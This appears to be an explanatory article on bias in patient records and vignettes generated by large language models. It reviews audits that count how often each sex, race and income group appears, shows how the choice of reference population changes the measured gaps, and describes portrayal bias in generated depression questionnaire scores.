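# Bias in health data generated by large language models, and how to check for it before clinical use

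## What LLM-generated health data is and how it can be biased

Synthetic health data resembles the records of real patients but describes no real person. Researchers have long made such data to run simulations or fill in missing values. The older methods followed statistical rules that a person could trace and audit, according to *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*. In recent years, a growing share of synthetic health data has come from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write new text. An LLM asked for a patient with lupus returns an age, a history, blood results and a treatment plan within seconds.

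A generated record like this can look sensible and still belong to a misleading dataset. Nobody can tell from one lupus patient's record whether a thousand such records would include the right number of men, or whether the Black patients among them would be sicker than real Black patients are. These errors affect subgroups, meaning patients who share an attribute such as sex, race, age or income, and can be found only by looking at many records together.

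Generated health data comes in several forms. A vignette is a short description of a case, like those in exam questions. Clinical notes and discharge summaries imitate what doctors write in a patient's file. Tables hold one patient per row, with columns for measures such as age and blood pressure. A simulated patient is a character that the model plays in conversation so that a student can practise taking a history. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 59 peer-reviewed studies published between 2020 and April 2025. Of these, 78% generated text, about 14% generated tables, and the rest worked with images, audio or a mixture.

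Researchers use most of these records to train other models. In the review, 40 of the 59 studies used generated data alone for training, 15 combined it with real data, and four generated it mainly to protect privacy. Privacy is still a major argument for synthetic data, because hospitals can rarely share patient files, and records that describe no real person are easier to share. Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Health Data*, accept this argument but call the protection partial, since a generator that copies its source data too closely can still reveal something about the people in that data.

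LLM-generated health data is also used for teaching. The UK plans to raise its medical school places from 7,500 to 15,000 a year by 2031, and clinical placements are already short. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, describe simulated patients as one of the low-cost tools schools are adopting. Software developers also need patient data for testing. The generator in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) can produce cases of rare diseases for this purpose. It can also rewrite a note with the patient's gender switched, so that a tester can check whether the discharge summaries for the two versions differ.

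### Three routes to a generated record

The simplest way to generate a patient case is with a prompt that names a disease and little else. *Assessing Large Language Model Performance Related to Aging in Genetic Conditions* gives a typical one: "Generate a brief medical vignette of a [child/adult] with [genetic condition]", followed by a request for the most important clinical features. The prompt sets the age group and disease, and the model supplies the patient's sex, race, job and family. Some prompts ask for such details without specifying them. For *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, researchers asked three Chinese models for teaching cases of hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B that described each patient's ethnicity, education, income and insurance. They ran ten versions of the prompt 100 times for each disease and model, which gave 9,000 cases. When each request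 starts afresh like this, the process doesn't track how many men or poor patients the model has already generated.

The second route adds in-context examples, which are real or sample records placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. Two to five are typical, according to Rao and colleagues, but the sample can be larger. Lin, Yu and Lee (2025), in *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, gave OpenAI's o1 model a file of data from eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units, and asked for more rows of the same kind. With this route, the sample partly determines which kinds of patients appear in the generated data. If it includes records of three women in their eighties with heart failure, the model will probably generate more records of elderly women with heart failure.

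The remaining route is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on real records so that their patterns become part of the model. *Large language models and synthetic health data* (Smolyak, Bjarnadóttir and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from Borisov and colleagues for doing this with tables. A program turns each row into a sentence, such as "age is 71, sex is female, diabetes is yes". The model trains on these sentences and then writes new ones, which the program turns back into rows. Notes need no conversion. In a study that Rao and colleagues cite, researchers began each real discharge summary with a label showing whether the patient later returned to hospital. The fine-tuned model could then write new summaries for either kind of patient.

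About three quarters of the studies in the review relied on prompting and a fifth on fine-tuning, probably because a bare prompt needs no patient data, while fine-tuning needs access to real records, computing power and some expertise. Prompts can also include in-context examples, but using real ones means sending patient data to the model, and Smolyak and colleagues warn that a commercial provider's data policies may rule that out.

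### The wrong mix, the wrong portrait and the wrong links

A little notation helps to keep the possible faults apart. Take a collection of records for one disease. Let *g* be a patient's subgroup, *x* the features in the record (symptoms, test results, living conditions) and *y* an outcome such as death or readmission. The probability of drawing any particular record splits into three factors, where the upright bar means "given":

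P(*g*, *x*, *y*) = P(*g*) × P(*x* | *g*) × P(*y* | *x*, *g*)

An error in the first factor gives the collection the wrong mix of patients, such as too many men or hardly anyone over 60. An error in the second factor is portrayal bias, a systematic error in the symptoms, severity, behaviour or circumstances that the records give to a subgroup. For example, a set of depression records could include the right number of men but describe nearly all of them as heavy drinkers. The third factor covers the links between features and outcomes. If it is wrong, dangerously low blood pressure in generated intensive care data might have no bearing on who dies, or it might matter for white patients but not for Asian ones.

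The factors overlap somewhat. A false link between two features, such as age and kidney function, strictly belongs to the second factor, but in practice it does the same kind of damage as a false link to an outcome. Separating the factors is still useful because fixing one can leave another unchanged.

Lin and colleagues had o1 generate 1,000 patient records with 83 columns each under four prompting strategies, from a bare request to more elaborate instructions. They then trained a model on each set to predict death in intensive care and tested it on real patients. As the strategies grew more elaborate, individual columns came closer to the real ones, with the average distance falling by nearly half, but the predictions did not improve in step. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the simplest strategy scored 0.54 and the one with the closest columns scored 0.51. The strategy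 with the best score, 0.62, produced columns that matched the real ones rather poorly. This was a small test of one model, but it suggests that individual columns can become more realistic while the relationships between them remain wrong. o1 did better with fewer columns.

### The representation gap

The wrong mix is the easiest fault to measure. The representation gap is a subgroup's share of the generated records minus its share of the reference population, which is the real population that the records are meant to resemble:

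representation gap = generated share − reference share

Suppose a model writes 1,000 records of patients with hypertension and 957 of them describe men. If men make up 52.2% of real patients, the gap for men is 95.7 − 52.2 = +43.5 percentage points. A positive gap means the records include too many people from that group, and a negative gap means too few. If every record states the patient's sex, the gap for women is −43.5. Records that don't state the patient's sex lower both shares, so an auditor should count them separately.

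*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction and treats a difference of more than 20 percentage points as significant. Any threshold in percentage points is more likely to miss errors about small groups than errors about large ones. A group that makes up 15% of real patients could be missing entirely from the generated records without crossing the 20-point threshold, because its difference can't fall below −15. The paper also tries a 10-point threshold and statistical tests on the whole distribution, which are more likely to catch such a case. Other fairness measures avoid this weakness, and some also address portrayal and links.

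### Choosing the reference population

The 52.2% in the hypertension example looks like a plain fact, but somebody had to decide whom to count. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Hypertension Prevalence, Awareness, Treatment, and Control Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (2024) shows how much can hang on this. It reports a US survey from 2021 to 2023 that took people's blood pressure, and so picked up those who had no idea that it was high. Hypertension affected 50.8% of men and 44.6% of women. Among those affected, however, 63.6% of the women knew about it and only 55.2% of the men. Assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population, these rates and the survey's figures for younger adults give four different references:

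| Reference population (US adults) | Men's share | Gap if 95.7% of generated patients are men |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with hypertension | 53.2% | +42.5 points |
| Those who know they have it | 49.7% | +46.0 points |
| Everyone aged 18–39 with hypertension | 64.7% | +31.0 points |
| Those aged 18–39 who know they have it | 55.2% | +40.5 points |

The choice of comparison group barely matters for a generator this skewed, since every row shows far too many men, but it matters a good deal for a more accurate one. If a generator made half of its patients male, that share would nearly match people who know they have hypertension. It would be about 3 percentage points too low compared with everyone who has hypertension, and nearly 15 points too low for a tool meant to serve adults under 40.

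Counts of diagnosed cases are usually the easiest to get, but they reflect unequal access to care. In *Unveiling the hidden burden*, Barr, Head and colleagues (2025) compared the diagnoses that people in England reported with the results of screening in the same surveys. They estimated that 64% of people with signs of depression in 2019 had no diagnosis, and the share was higher in deprived areas. For hypertension, the share was 23%, and it was higher in better-off areas. Generated records that matched diagnosed cases would therefore include too few people with depression from deprived areas and too few with hypertension from better-off areas. The depression estimate is rough because it relies on a short questionnaire, but the difference between rich and poor areas grew when Barr and colleagues applied a stricter cut-off.

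Where a diagnosis was recorded also matters. *Inequalities in the prevalence recording of 205 chronic conditions* covers 12 million patients of England's National Health Service. About 63% of the diagnoses appeared only in primary care records and 15% only in hospital records, with small differences between ethnic groups, so a reference built from hospital files alone would miss most of them. The source of the subgroup labels can also change the result. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* found that the estimated rate of hypertension among Hispanic patients fell by nearly 4 percentage points when race and ethnicity came from US census data instead of patients' health records.

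Sometimes nobody has measured the true prevalence. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) offers a partial solution for conditions that often go unreported. The method uses each patient's symptoms to estimate a score proportional to the probability that the patient has the condition. Dividing one group's average score by another's gives the ratio of their prevalences, because the unknown constant of proportionality cancels. That ratio and the sizes of the two groups are enough to work out each group's share of cases, which is all that is needed to calculate the representation gap. However, the method assumes that two patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition whichever group they belong to. That may well be false where a disease causes different symptoms in women and men.

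The intended use of the data should determine which reference population it is compared with. Veenhuizen and O'Malley compared their simulated patients with the census of England and Wales, a reasonable baseline for a general teaching cohort, although people who see a doctor are not a random sample of the population. For testing a symptom checker, the people who use such services are a better reference, and *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* builds its vignettes on that principle. A developer may also depart from the reference on purpose. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* distinguishes synthetic populations that serve as a reference from oversampling for training, which adds extra patients from a rare group. A representation gap in an oversampled dataset is not a fault, provided that the people who use it later know about it.

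Such oversampling is also why many people hope generated data will help groups that are poorly represented in real data. Racial minorities are under-represented in clinical trials and health records, so prediction models have fewer examples to learn from and often do worse for them. Smolyak and colleagues suggest that generated records could make up some of the shortfall, and Lin and colleagues list better representation among the method's attractions. Susser and colleagues think this is plausible in some settings, but they worry that researchers will turn to cheap synthetic patients instead of doing the slow and costly work of recruiting real people from hard-to-reach communities, and that medicine will keep relying on the narrow range of patients in its current datasets.

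## Which patients are over- and under-represented

To measure representation gaps, researchers ask a model hundreds of times for a patient with a named disease and count how often each demographic group appears. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for most later audits in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for patients with 18 diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they ran ten prompts 100 times each, requesting anything from a one-line summary to a case report. The resulting 1,000 patients per diagnosis were enough to detect a gap of about seven percentage points. The researchers compared the patients' demographics with published US figures.

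GPT-4 got the demographic mix of patients wrong for every diagnosis. It matched the real figures only for the sex of patients with prostate cancer and with pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and each of these conditions occurs almost entirely in one sex. One of the most lopsided sets was for sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs. Of the 1,000 patients, 966 were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. Black people and women have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but a student learning from these cases would rarely see a patient who was neither.

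Rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis affect more women than men, and GPT-4 exaggerated this too, making women 97% and 96% of the cases that stated a sex. For colon cancer and COVID-19, which affect the sexes about equally, it generated far more men than women. It generally generated too few Hispanic and Asian patients, but too many for hepatitis B and tuberculosis. Telling GPT-4 that the request came from a medical educator in the US made little difference. Naming Canada or Norway produced more white patients for most diseases, but GPT-4 still generated too many Black patients with sarcoidosis and too many Asian patients with hepatitis B.

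GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the patterns in its output still matter for teaching. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of teaching cases written by LLMs, published up to May 2026. Forty used models from the GPT-4 family, mostly with fairly simple prompts.

### Seven open models and 140,000 records

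Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, ran a much larger count on seven models that anyone can download: two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, three of Alibaba's Qwen and two of Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts, so Yi-34B has 34 billion. The researchers ran ten prompts 100 times on each model for each of 20 diseases, which included epidemics, chronic conditions, mental illness and rare disorders. This produced 20,000 records per model, or 140,000 in all. A program extracted each patient's sex and race, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

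Huang and colleagues calculated a completeness score for each model, which is the share of its records that contain every required attribute, in this study just sex and race. The score doesn't measure whether the records make medical sense. Yi-34B scored highest, at 96.8%, and Qwen-1.8B lowest, at 63.4%. They conclude that larger models write more complete records. This holds at the extremes, but Qwen-14B scored 88.8%, below Qwen-7B (90.9%) and both Llama models (about 93%).

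They measure bias by the representation gap, which they call the "statistical parity difference". In fairness research, that term usually means a difference between two groups' outcomes. They label a group over-represented if its gap is above +10 points and under-represented if it is below −10.

The real shares are US figures for all seven models, although five of the models come from Chinese companies. The sources for these shares also count different things. They include a study of deaths from endocarditis, an analysis of sarcoidosis based on health care use, and official counts of reported syphilis cases. As with hypertension, a different reference population could move some of these gaps by several points, but it could not explain the many gaps of 40 points.

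### Women disappear from most diseases

The table gives women's share of the records written by the largest model in each family, as a percentage of all records.

| Disease | Real patients | Qwen-14B | Llama 2-13B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 89.3 | 97.9 | 93.7 | 99.3 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 75.8 | 97.3 | 91.1 | 77.7 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74.1 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| Major depression | 63.3 | 98.5 | 84.8 | 44.3 |
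| Huntington disease | 50.0 | 24.2 | 7.7 | 19.6 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 49.0 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hypertension | 47.8 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| COVID-19 | 45.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Colon cancer | 42.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| HIV | 18.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.1 |

For diseases where women are a clear majority of real patients, these models usually overstated women's share. For other diseases, they generated mostly men. Qwen-14B's 1,000 colon cancer records included no women. Across the 17 diseases for which Huang and colleagues tabulate both sexes, women's share of the generated records was a median of 23 to 38 percentage points below their share of real patients in six of the seven models. In Qwen-1.8B, the median was slightly above their real share.

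The models seem to generate male patients by default, and women only when the disease is strongly associated with women. Huang and colleagues instead interpret the results mainly as exaggeration of whichever sex is in the majority. That explanation fits lupus and HIV well but not Huntington disease, which affects men and women equally. All three models in the table made at least 75% of their Huntington patients male.

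Two other audits support this reading. Both used reference populations in which women are the majority of hypertension patients, so models that simply exaggerated the majority should have generated too many women. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) reports that men were about 49% of real patients but 88% of those GPT-4 generated. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, men were 42% of patients in the Chinese national data but 79% of those generated by Baidu's Ernie model.

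Krieger and colleagues also show that the default can weaken from one model to the next. They asked GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o for 15,000 cases each, covering 15 heart and blood vessel conditions. GPT-4 wrote too many men for 14 of the conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o did so for 11, by an average of 19 percentage points, and wrote too many women for the other four. It was still far from the real proportions for some common emergencies, such as heart attacks, where men made up 93% of its patients but make up about 61% of real ones.

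Yi-34B departs from this pattern for two conditions. Women's share of its multiple sclerosis records is only 1.9 percentage points above the real figure. Its depression records include more men than women, although most real patients with depression are women.

### Records that leave out the patient's sex

Some of the gaps that Huang and colleagues report are misleading because they calculate percentages from all 1,000 records for a disease, including records that omit the patient's sex. For syphilis, Llama 2-7B described 79.1% of patients as men and 0.7% as women, and omitted the sex of the other 20.2%. Since 79.7% of real patients are men, the reported gap for men is only −0.6 points, even though men make up 99% of the records that include a sex.

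Dividing by the records with a stated sex changes several other results too:

| Records | Men (%) | Women (%) | Not stated (%) | Reported gap for men | Gap among records stating a sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis, Llama 2-7B | 79.1 | 0.7 | 20.2 | −0.6 | +19.4 |
| HIV, Llama 2-13B | 78.9 | 0.3 | 20.8 | −2.2 | +18.5 |
| HIV, Llama 2-7B | 67.8 | 8.1 | 24.1 | −13.3 | +8.2 |

The correction reverses the finding in the last row. Llama 2-7B under-represented men with HIV by the paper's threshold, but its usable records contain too many of them. The correction can also remove an apparent bias. Qwen-1.8B seems to generate too few women with lupus, with a gap of −12.1 points, but women are 91.1% of patients in its records that state a sex, within two points of the real figure.

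Missing labels also complicate the paper's best-known claim, that larger models are more biased, because the smaller models omit sex and race more often. Qwen-1.8B and Yi-6B had statistically significant sex gaps in 14 diseases, against 17 or 18 for the other models, and Huang and colleagues attribute the lower count mainly to invalid records.

Within each family, the larger model is more lopsided for most diseases, so the claim has some support. But the paper reports that the trend in sex bias was not statistically significant, then describes a "substantial positive correlation" in its discussion. Seven models from three families are too few to settle whether larger models are more biased, and there are many exceptions. For an infection of the heart's tricuspid valve, men made up 98.4% of the patients written by Llama 2-7B and 89.1% of those written by the larger Llama 2-13B. The smallest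 model, Qwen-1.8B, is also biased, often in the opposite direction from the larger models. Men are 55% of real COVID-19 patients but only 31% of those it wrote with a stated sex.

### Race: small averages, large errors

Across all seven models and 20 diseases, Huang and colleagues found average gaps of +1.1 points for Black patients, +0.9 for white patients, −0.8 for Asian patients and −11.9 for Hispanic patients. Only the Hispanic average fairly summarizes the models' output, since every model generated too few Hispanic patients, with averages between −9.5 and −13.3 points. Missing labels don't explain the shortfall, because Yi-34B included a race in nearly all its records and still averaged −13 points.

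The average error for Asian patients is close to zero, but its standard deviation is 12 points, so large errors in opposite directions are cancelling out. Hepatitis B is probably one of the main sources of these errors. Of the hepatitis B patients Qwen-14B generated, none were Black and 11.2% were white, so the other 88.8% were Asian, Hispanic or had no stated race. In the reference figures, everyone other than Black and white patients makes up about 41%. Most of the excess is presumably Asian, as it was with GPT-4. A surplus of that size in one disease can offset a shortage of Asian patients in many others.

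The cancellation is easier to see for Black patients, because the paper gives their share for every disease and model. The table shows some of these shares as percentages of all records.

| Disease | Real patients | Qwen-14B | Llama 2-13B | Yi-34B | Yi-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 14.7 | 49.7 | 71.8 | 77.2 | 1.1 |
| Pre-eclampsia | 18.0 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 69.1 | 7.2 |
| Tuberculosis | 19.4 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 73.8 | 4.3 |
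| Lupus | 28.4 | 28.8 | 72.6 | 57.1 | 0.9 |
| Sarcoidosis | 33.2 | 92.6 | 53.9 | 88.2 | 11.9 |
| HIV | 41.7 | 88.9 | 67.6 | 95.6 | 14.8 |
| Multiple myeloma | 21.2 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 25.0 | 8.3 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 0.4 |
| Hepatitis B | 30.4 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 1.1 |

For the first six diseases, the three larger models mostly generated far too many Black patients. For the last three, every model in the study generated too few. Black people make up 21% of real patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, which is well above their share of the US population. A model that only exaggerated real differences in risk should therefore have generated too many Black patients with the disease, but only 2.3% of the patients Llama 2-13B generated were Black. The models seem to have exaggerated some real associations and missed others. A later section discusses the reasons.

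Yi-6B generated too few Black patients for all 20 diseases, by 17 points on average. Yi-34B, a larger version of the same model, generated too many, by 14.9 points on average. (One sentence in the paper prints that figure with a minus sign, but the table and abstract give it as positive.) Switching to the larger model would therefore have replaced serious under-representation of Black patients with serious over-representation.

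Extra white patients offset much of the shortfall in other groups. Six of the seven models generated too many white patients with colon cancer, bacterial pneumonia, rheumatoid arthritis, Huntington disease, multiple myeloma and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. Llama 2-13B made 98.8% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients white, compared with 53.7% of real patients. The exception each time was Qwen-1.8B, whose average gap for white patients was −20 points. This is weak evidence that it under-represents white patients, because it left race out of about a third of its records.

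### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps might include how common a disease is in each group, which the model could use to choose a patient. Docking and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They used Zack and colleagues' list of 18 conditions and the same scheme of ten prompts run 100 times each, but specified a US population. Together, the two models wrote 36,000 vignettes.

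The racial mix was less accurate for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-4. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. For sex, the count was 10 for o3-mini and 12 for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.

Most of the deterioration on race comes from over-representing Black patients. Their median gap was +15 points with GPT-4, +31 with DeepSeek-R1 and +44 with o3-mini. This means o3-mini overstated their share by 44 points or more in at least nine of the 18 conditions, so the problem extends well beyond a few stereotyped diseases such as sarcoidosis. The same model did not over-represent Asian patients in any condition. Its largest shortfall for Asian patients was 37 points, which is possible only for a disease where at least 37% of real patients are Asian. On this list that is probably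 hepatitis B or tuberculosis, for which GPT-4 generated too many Asian patients.

Docking and colleagues also read the reasoning traces, the text of those intermediate steps, for 20 randomly chosen DeepSeek-R1 vignettes. Where the model chose a patient's demographics, the traces included phrases linking disease and group, such as "more prevalent in", but never a proportion. That lupus is more common in Black women is a reason to make any single lupus patient a Black woman, and without a proportion, nothing in the reasoning leads the model to choose a different group for the next patient. Docking and colleagues suggest that spelling out the association may even strengthen it, which would explain why these models did worse than GPT-4, but 20 traces from one model are weak evidence for this.

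Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's results from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the model with their own prompts, which weakens the comparison. However, the mention of the US is unlikely to explain the difference, because adding it barely changed GPT-4's output and should bring a model closer to US figures.

### What is known about newer models

Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, tested more recent models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote 100 cases for each of ten diseases. Xing and Gouliev instructed the models to follow the real distribution of races, but all five departed from it significantly for all ten diseases. They summarised each model's departure with a chi-square statistic, which is higher when the number of patients of each race is further from the expected number. GPT-4.1 came closest to the real distribution,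 with an average of 152, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest away, at 211. All five models did worst on prostate cancer. The statistic adds up squared differences across races, so it can't show which groups were over- or under-represented, and the paper gives no breakdown by group.

The evidence for models released since then is indirect. *Hearsay* (2026) asked three models to diagnose a medical image that nobody had attached, and varied the patient's age, sex and race. When GPT-5.4 named a disease anyway, it mostly chose sarcoidosis if the request was for a chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black patient. It named multiple sclerosis in 77% of answers about brain scans of young women. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually declined to invent a diagnosis. The experiment can't measure a representation gap because it specifies the group and records the disease, whereas the counts start with the disease.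 But it suggests that a 2026 model still had some of the associations behind GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests models from six families by changing the race or sex of a patient in a fixed case and comparing the answers. Such a test can't show which patients a model generates when the prompt doesn't specify them. Nobody appears to have published a count of the patients generated by models released in late 2026, so it remains unknown whether they are better or worse than earlier models.

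### Age, education and ethnic minorities outside the US

The large audits counted sex and race but not age. The clearest evidence on age comes from Veenhuizen and O'Malley, who asked GPT-3.5 and a small GPT-4 model from July 2024 for 250 UK patients each, without naming a disease. GPT-3.5's patients were all aged 25 to 47, and the GPT-4 model's were all aged 25 to 56. Both sets left out people under 25 and people aged 60 or more, who together make up 53% of the population of England and Wales. Older people see doctors more often, so a comparison with real patients would probably have shown a larger gap.

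The patients were also very similar. Of the 250 that GPT-4 generated, 71% were between 45 and 49, 93% were men and 186 were named John. They had only nine combinations of first name and surname. GPT-3.5's patients were more varied, with 104 name combinations, and 65% of those whose names indicated a sex were men.

Its ethnic mix is harder to judge. A statistical tool that estimates ethnicity from names put the White British share at 74.4%, the same as the census figure, and found no Black or Asian patients, who make up about 13% of the population. But many Black British people have names such as John Smith, so the tool may have missed some Black patients. The GPT-4 model produced too few names for the tool to make an estimate.

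The Chinese audit in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* also covers education and ethnic minority status, and the models differ on both. Among real Chinese patients with hypertension, 79.5% have little education, compared with 90.9% of those generated by Ernie, 33.3% by Baichuan and 17.8% by Qwen. Ethnic minorities make up 10.3% of real hypertension patients, but 20.2% of Qwen's, 1.5% of Ernie's and none of Baichuan's. For hepatitis B, though, all three models generated too many highly educated patients. A clinic serving poor rural patients would get very different records depending on which model it used.

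### Ranking the groups

The table shows the average gaps for the seven open models and the median gaps for the two reasoning models, in percentage points. The open models' figure for women is instead the range of their seven medians, calculated from the published tables.

| Group | Seven open models | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −38 to +4 | −27 | −23 |
| Hispanic patients | −11.9 | −14 | −8.8 |
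| Asian patients | −0.8 | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| White patients | +0.9 | −8.2 | −21 |
| Black patients | +1.1 | +44 | +31 |

Women have the largest shortfall, though its size depends partly on which diseases the auditors chose. Only five of the 17 diseases with full figures for both sexes in Huang and colleagues have a clear majority of women. Including more autoimmune diseases would have made women look better represented without making their representation any less distorted.

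Hispanic patients are the most consistently underrepresented. Their average or median gap is negative in all nine models, and GPT-4 also generated too few of them for most diseases. Their gap is smaller than women's because they are a smaller group. Hispanic people make up roughly a fifth of the US population, so a shortfall of 14 points can mean that most of the expected Hispanic patients are missing. The Asian gaps are also more serious than they look because the group is small. Asian patients tend to be underrepresented overall but, in some models, are far too common among hepatitis B cases. Native American, multiracial and transgender patients do not appear in the ranking because these audits had no separate category for them.

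Black patients are the main group that models over-represent, especially in hypertension, pre-eclampsia, lupus, sarcoidosis and HIV. Docking and colleagues found this in the first four conditions with both reasoning models and with GPT-4. But models under-represent Black patients in some other conditions. Llama 2-13B, for example, generated nearly five times the real share of Black patients for hypertension but about a tenth of it for multiple myeloma.

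## How generated records portray different groups

A researcher can separate portrayal bias from errors in the mix of patients by fixing each patient's race, gender and income in the prompt and having the model generate only the symptoms. Any remaining error comes from how the model describes each group.

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) took this approach to depression. The study combined five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses into 120 demographic profiles. The gender identities were transgender men and women, and cisgender men and women, whose gender matches their sex at birth. Four inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, responded as each patient. Half the prompts listed the patient's details as a clinician might enter them, and the other half gave the same details in the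 first person. Running each prompt 30 times on each model produced 28,800 responses.

Each response contained scores on several questionnaires. The main results concern the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire that measures how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of eight symptoms: loss of interest, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, appetite changes, low self-worth, trouble concentrating, and slowed or restless movement. Each symptom is scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 24. Scores of 5 to 9 indicate mild depression, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe. Ten is the usual threshold for moving from watchful waiting to active treatment.

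The models were prompted to give statistically likely answers for each group in the US population. Keough compared the results with NHANES, a national health survey in which American adults answered the same questions between 2005 and 2018. The main comparisons use only the cisgender profiles because NHANES doesn't record gender identity, and because transgender people make up half of the profiles but under 1% of adults.

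### Too much mild depression and no severe cases

The table gives average PHQ-8 scores. The figures for race and income cover cisgender profiles only.

| Group | Real average | Generated average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | +4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | +3.77 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | +3.92 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | +3.96 |
| Cisgender men | 2.50 | 6.57 | +4.07 |
| Cisgender women | 3.44 | 7.41 | +3.97 |
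| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | +5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | +3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | +2.75 |
| Transgender men | no national figure | 9.93 | unknown |
| Transgender women | no national figure | 10.14 | unknown |

The generated records overstated depression by 2.8 to 5.5 points in every group that had a real figure for comparison, and each model overstated it in all of these groups. Among the generated cisgender patients, 18.2% scored 10 or higher, the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults. DeepSeek-V3 was closest to the real rate, at 9.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash was furthest from it, at 23.6%.

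The scores also have the wrong spread. Among real adults, 77% have few symptoms and score 4 or less, while a small minority score very high. The models put 55% of cisgender patients in the mild band, which contains only 15% of real adults. DeepSeek-V3 put 87% of them there. About 0.6% of adults have severe depression, so the 14,400 cisgender responses should include roughly 86 severe cases, but they include none.

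This may partly result from the method. A model that answers each request with a typical member of the group will never produce a rare one. Keough accepts that the design can't test whether the models reproduce the full variety within a group. But many generated datasets are made with the same kind of repeated, independent requests, so severe cases could easily be missing from those too.

### How much of the inflation is real

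The size of the inflation depends on which NHANES survey is used for comparison. Interviewers asked the depression questions in person until 2020, and people tend to report more symptoms when they answer privately. In the 2021–2023 survey, people answered on a computer, and depression had probably become more common by then. Keough found that every gap was about a point smaller when measured against the newer figures, but the smallest was still +1.83.

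The prompt also mixed two reference populations. It asked for a "standardized patient", the term for someone who plays a patient in medical training, and for symptoms typical of the US population, but people who go to a doctor are more depressed on average than people who don't. Keough estimates from published subgroup figures that primary care patients average between 4.6 and 5.6. The generated cisgender average of 7.0 is 1.4 to 2.4 points higher, which is about a third to three fifths of its gap with the general population. One online panel of American adults averaged 6.4, nearly as high as the models, although panels that people choose to join tend to overstate depression.

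The models seem to exaggerate depression, but perhaps by only half as much as the headline figures suggest. The missing severe cases are harder to dismiss, because they should be more common among patients than in the general public.

Keough worked alone and without funding, and tested only low-cost models between December 2025 and January 2026. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were already old by then, and stronger models may behave differently. The data and code are public, so other researchers can check the calculations.

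### Race differences vanish and income differences grow

Black adults in the survey average 0.33 points above white adults, and Hispanic adults 0.24 above. In the generated data, Black patients average 0.13 points below white patients and Hispanic patients 0.03 below, but neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between Black and white patients also varies by model. Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 scored Black patients 0.4 and 0.6 points lower than white patients, respectively, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini scored them about 0.2 points higher.

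A third of a point on a 24-point scale would make no difference to one patient's care, but it matters to researchers studying health inequality, because an analysis of these records would find no gap between Black and white patients where the survey shows one. This result is also more reliable than the finding that scores are inflated overall. If the survey method lowers everyone's score by the same amount, that error disappears when one group's average is subtracted from another's.

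The generated data preserve one racial difference. Asian adults average 0.76 points below white adults in the survey and 1.07 points below in the generated data. The generated gap looks exaggerated, but the difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant. The survey also identified Asian respondents separately only from 2011, so its averages for Asian and white adults cover different years.

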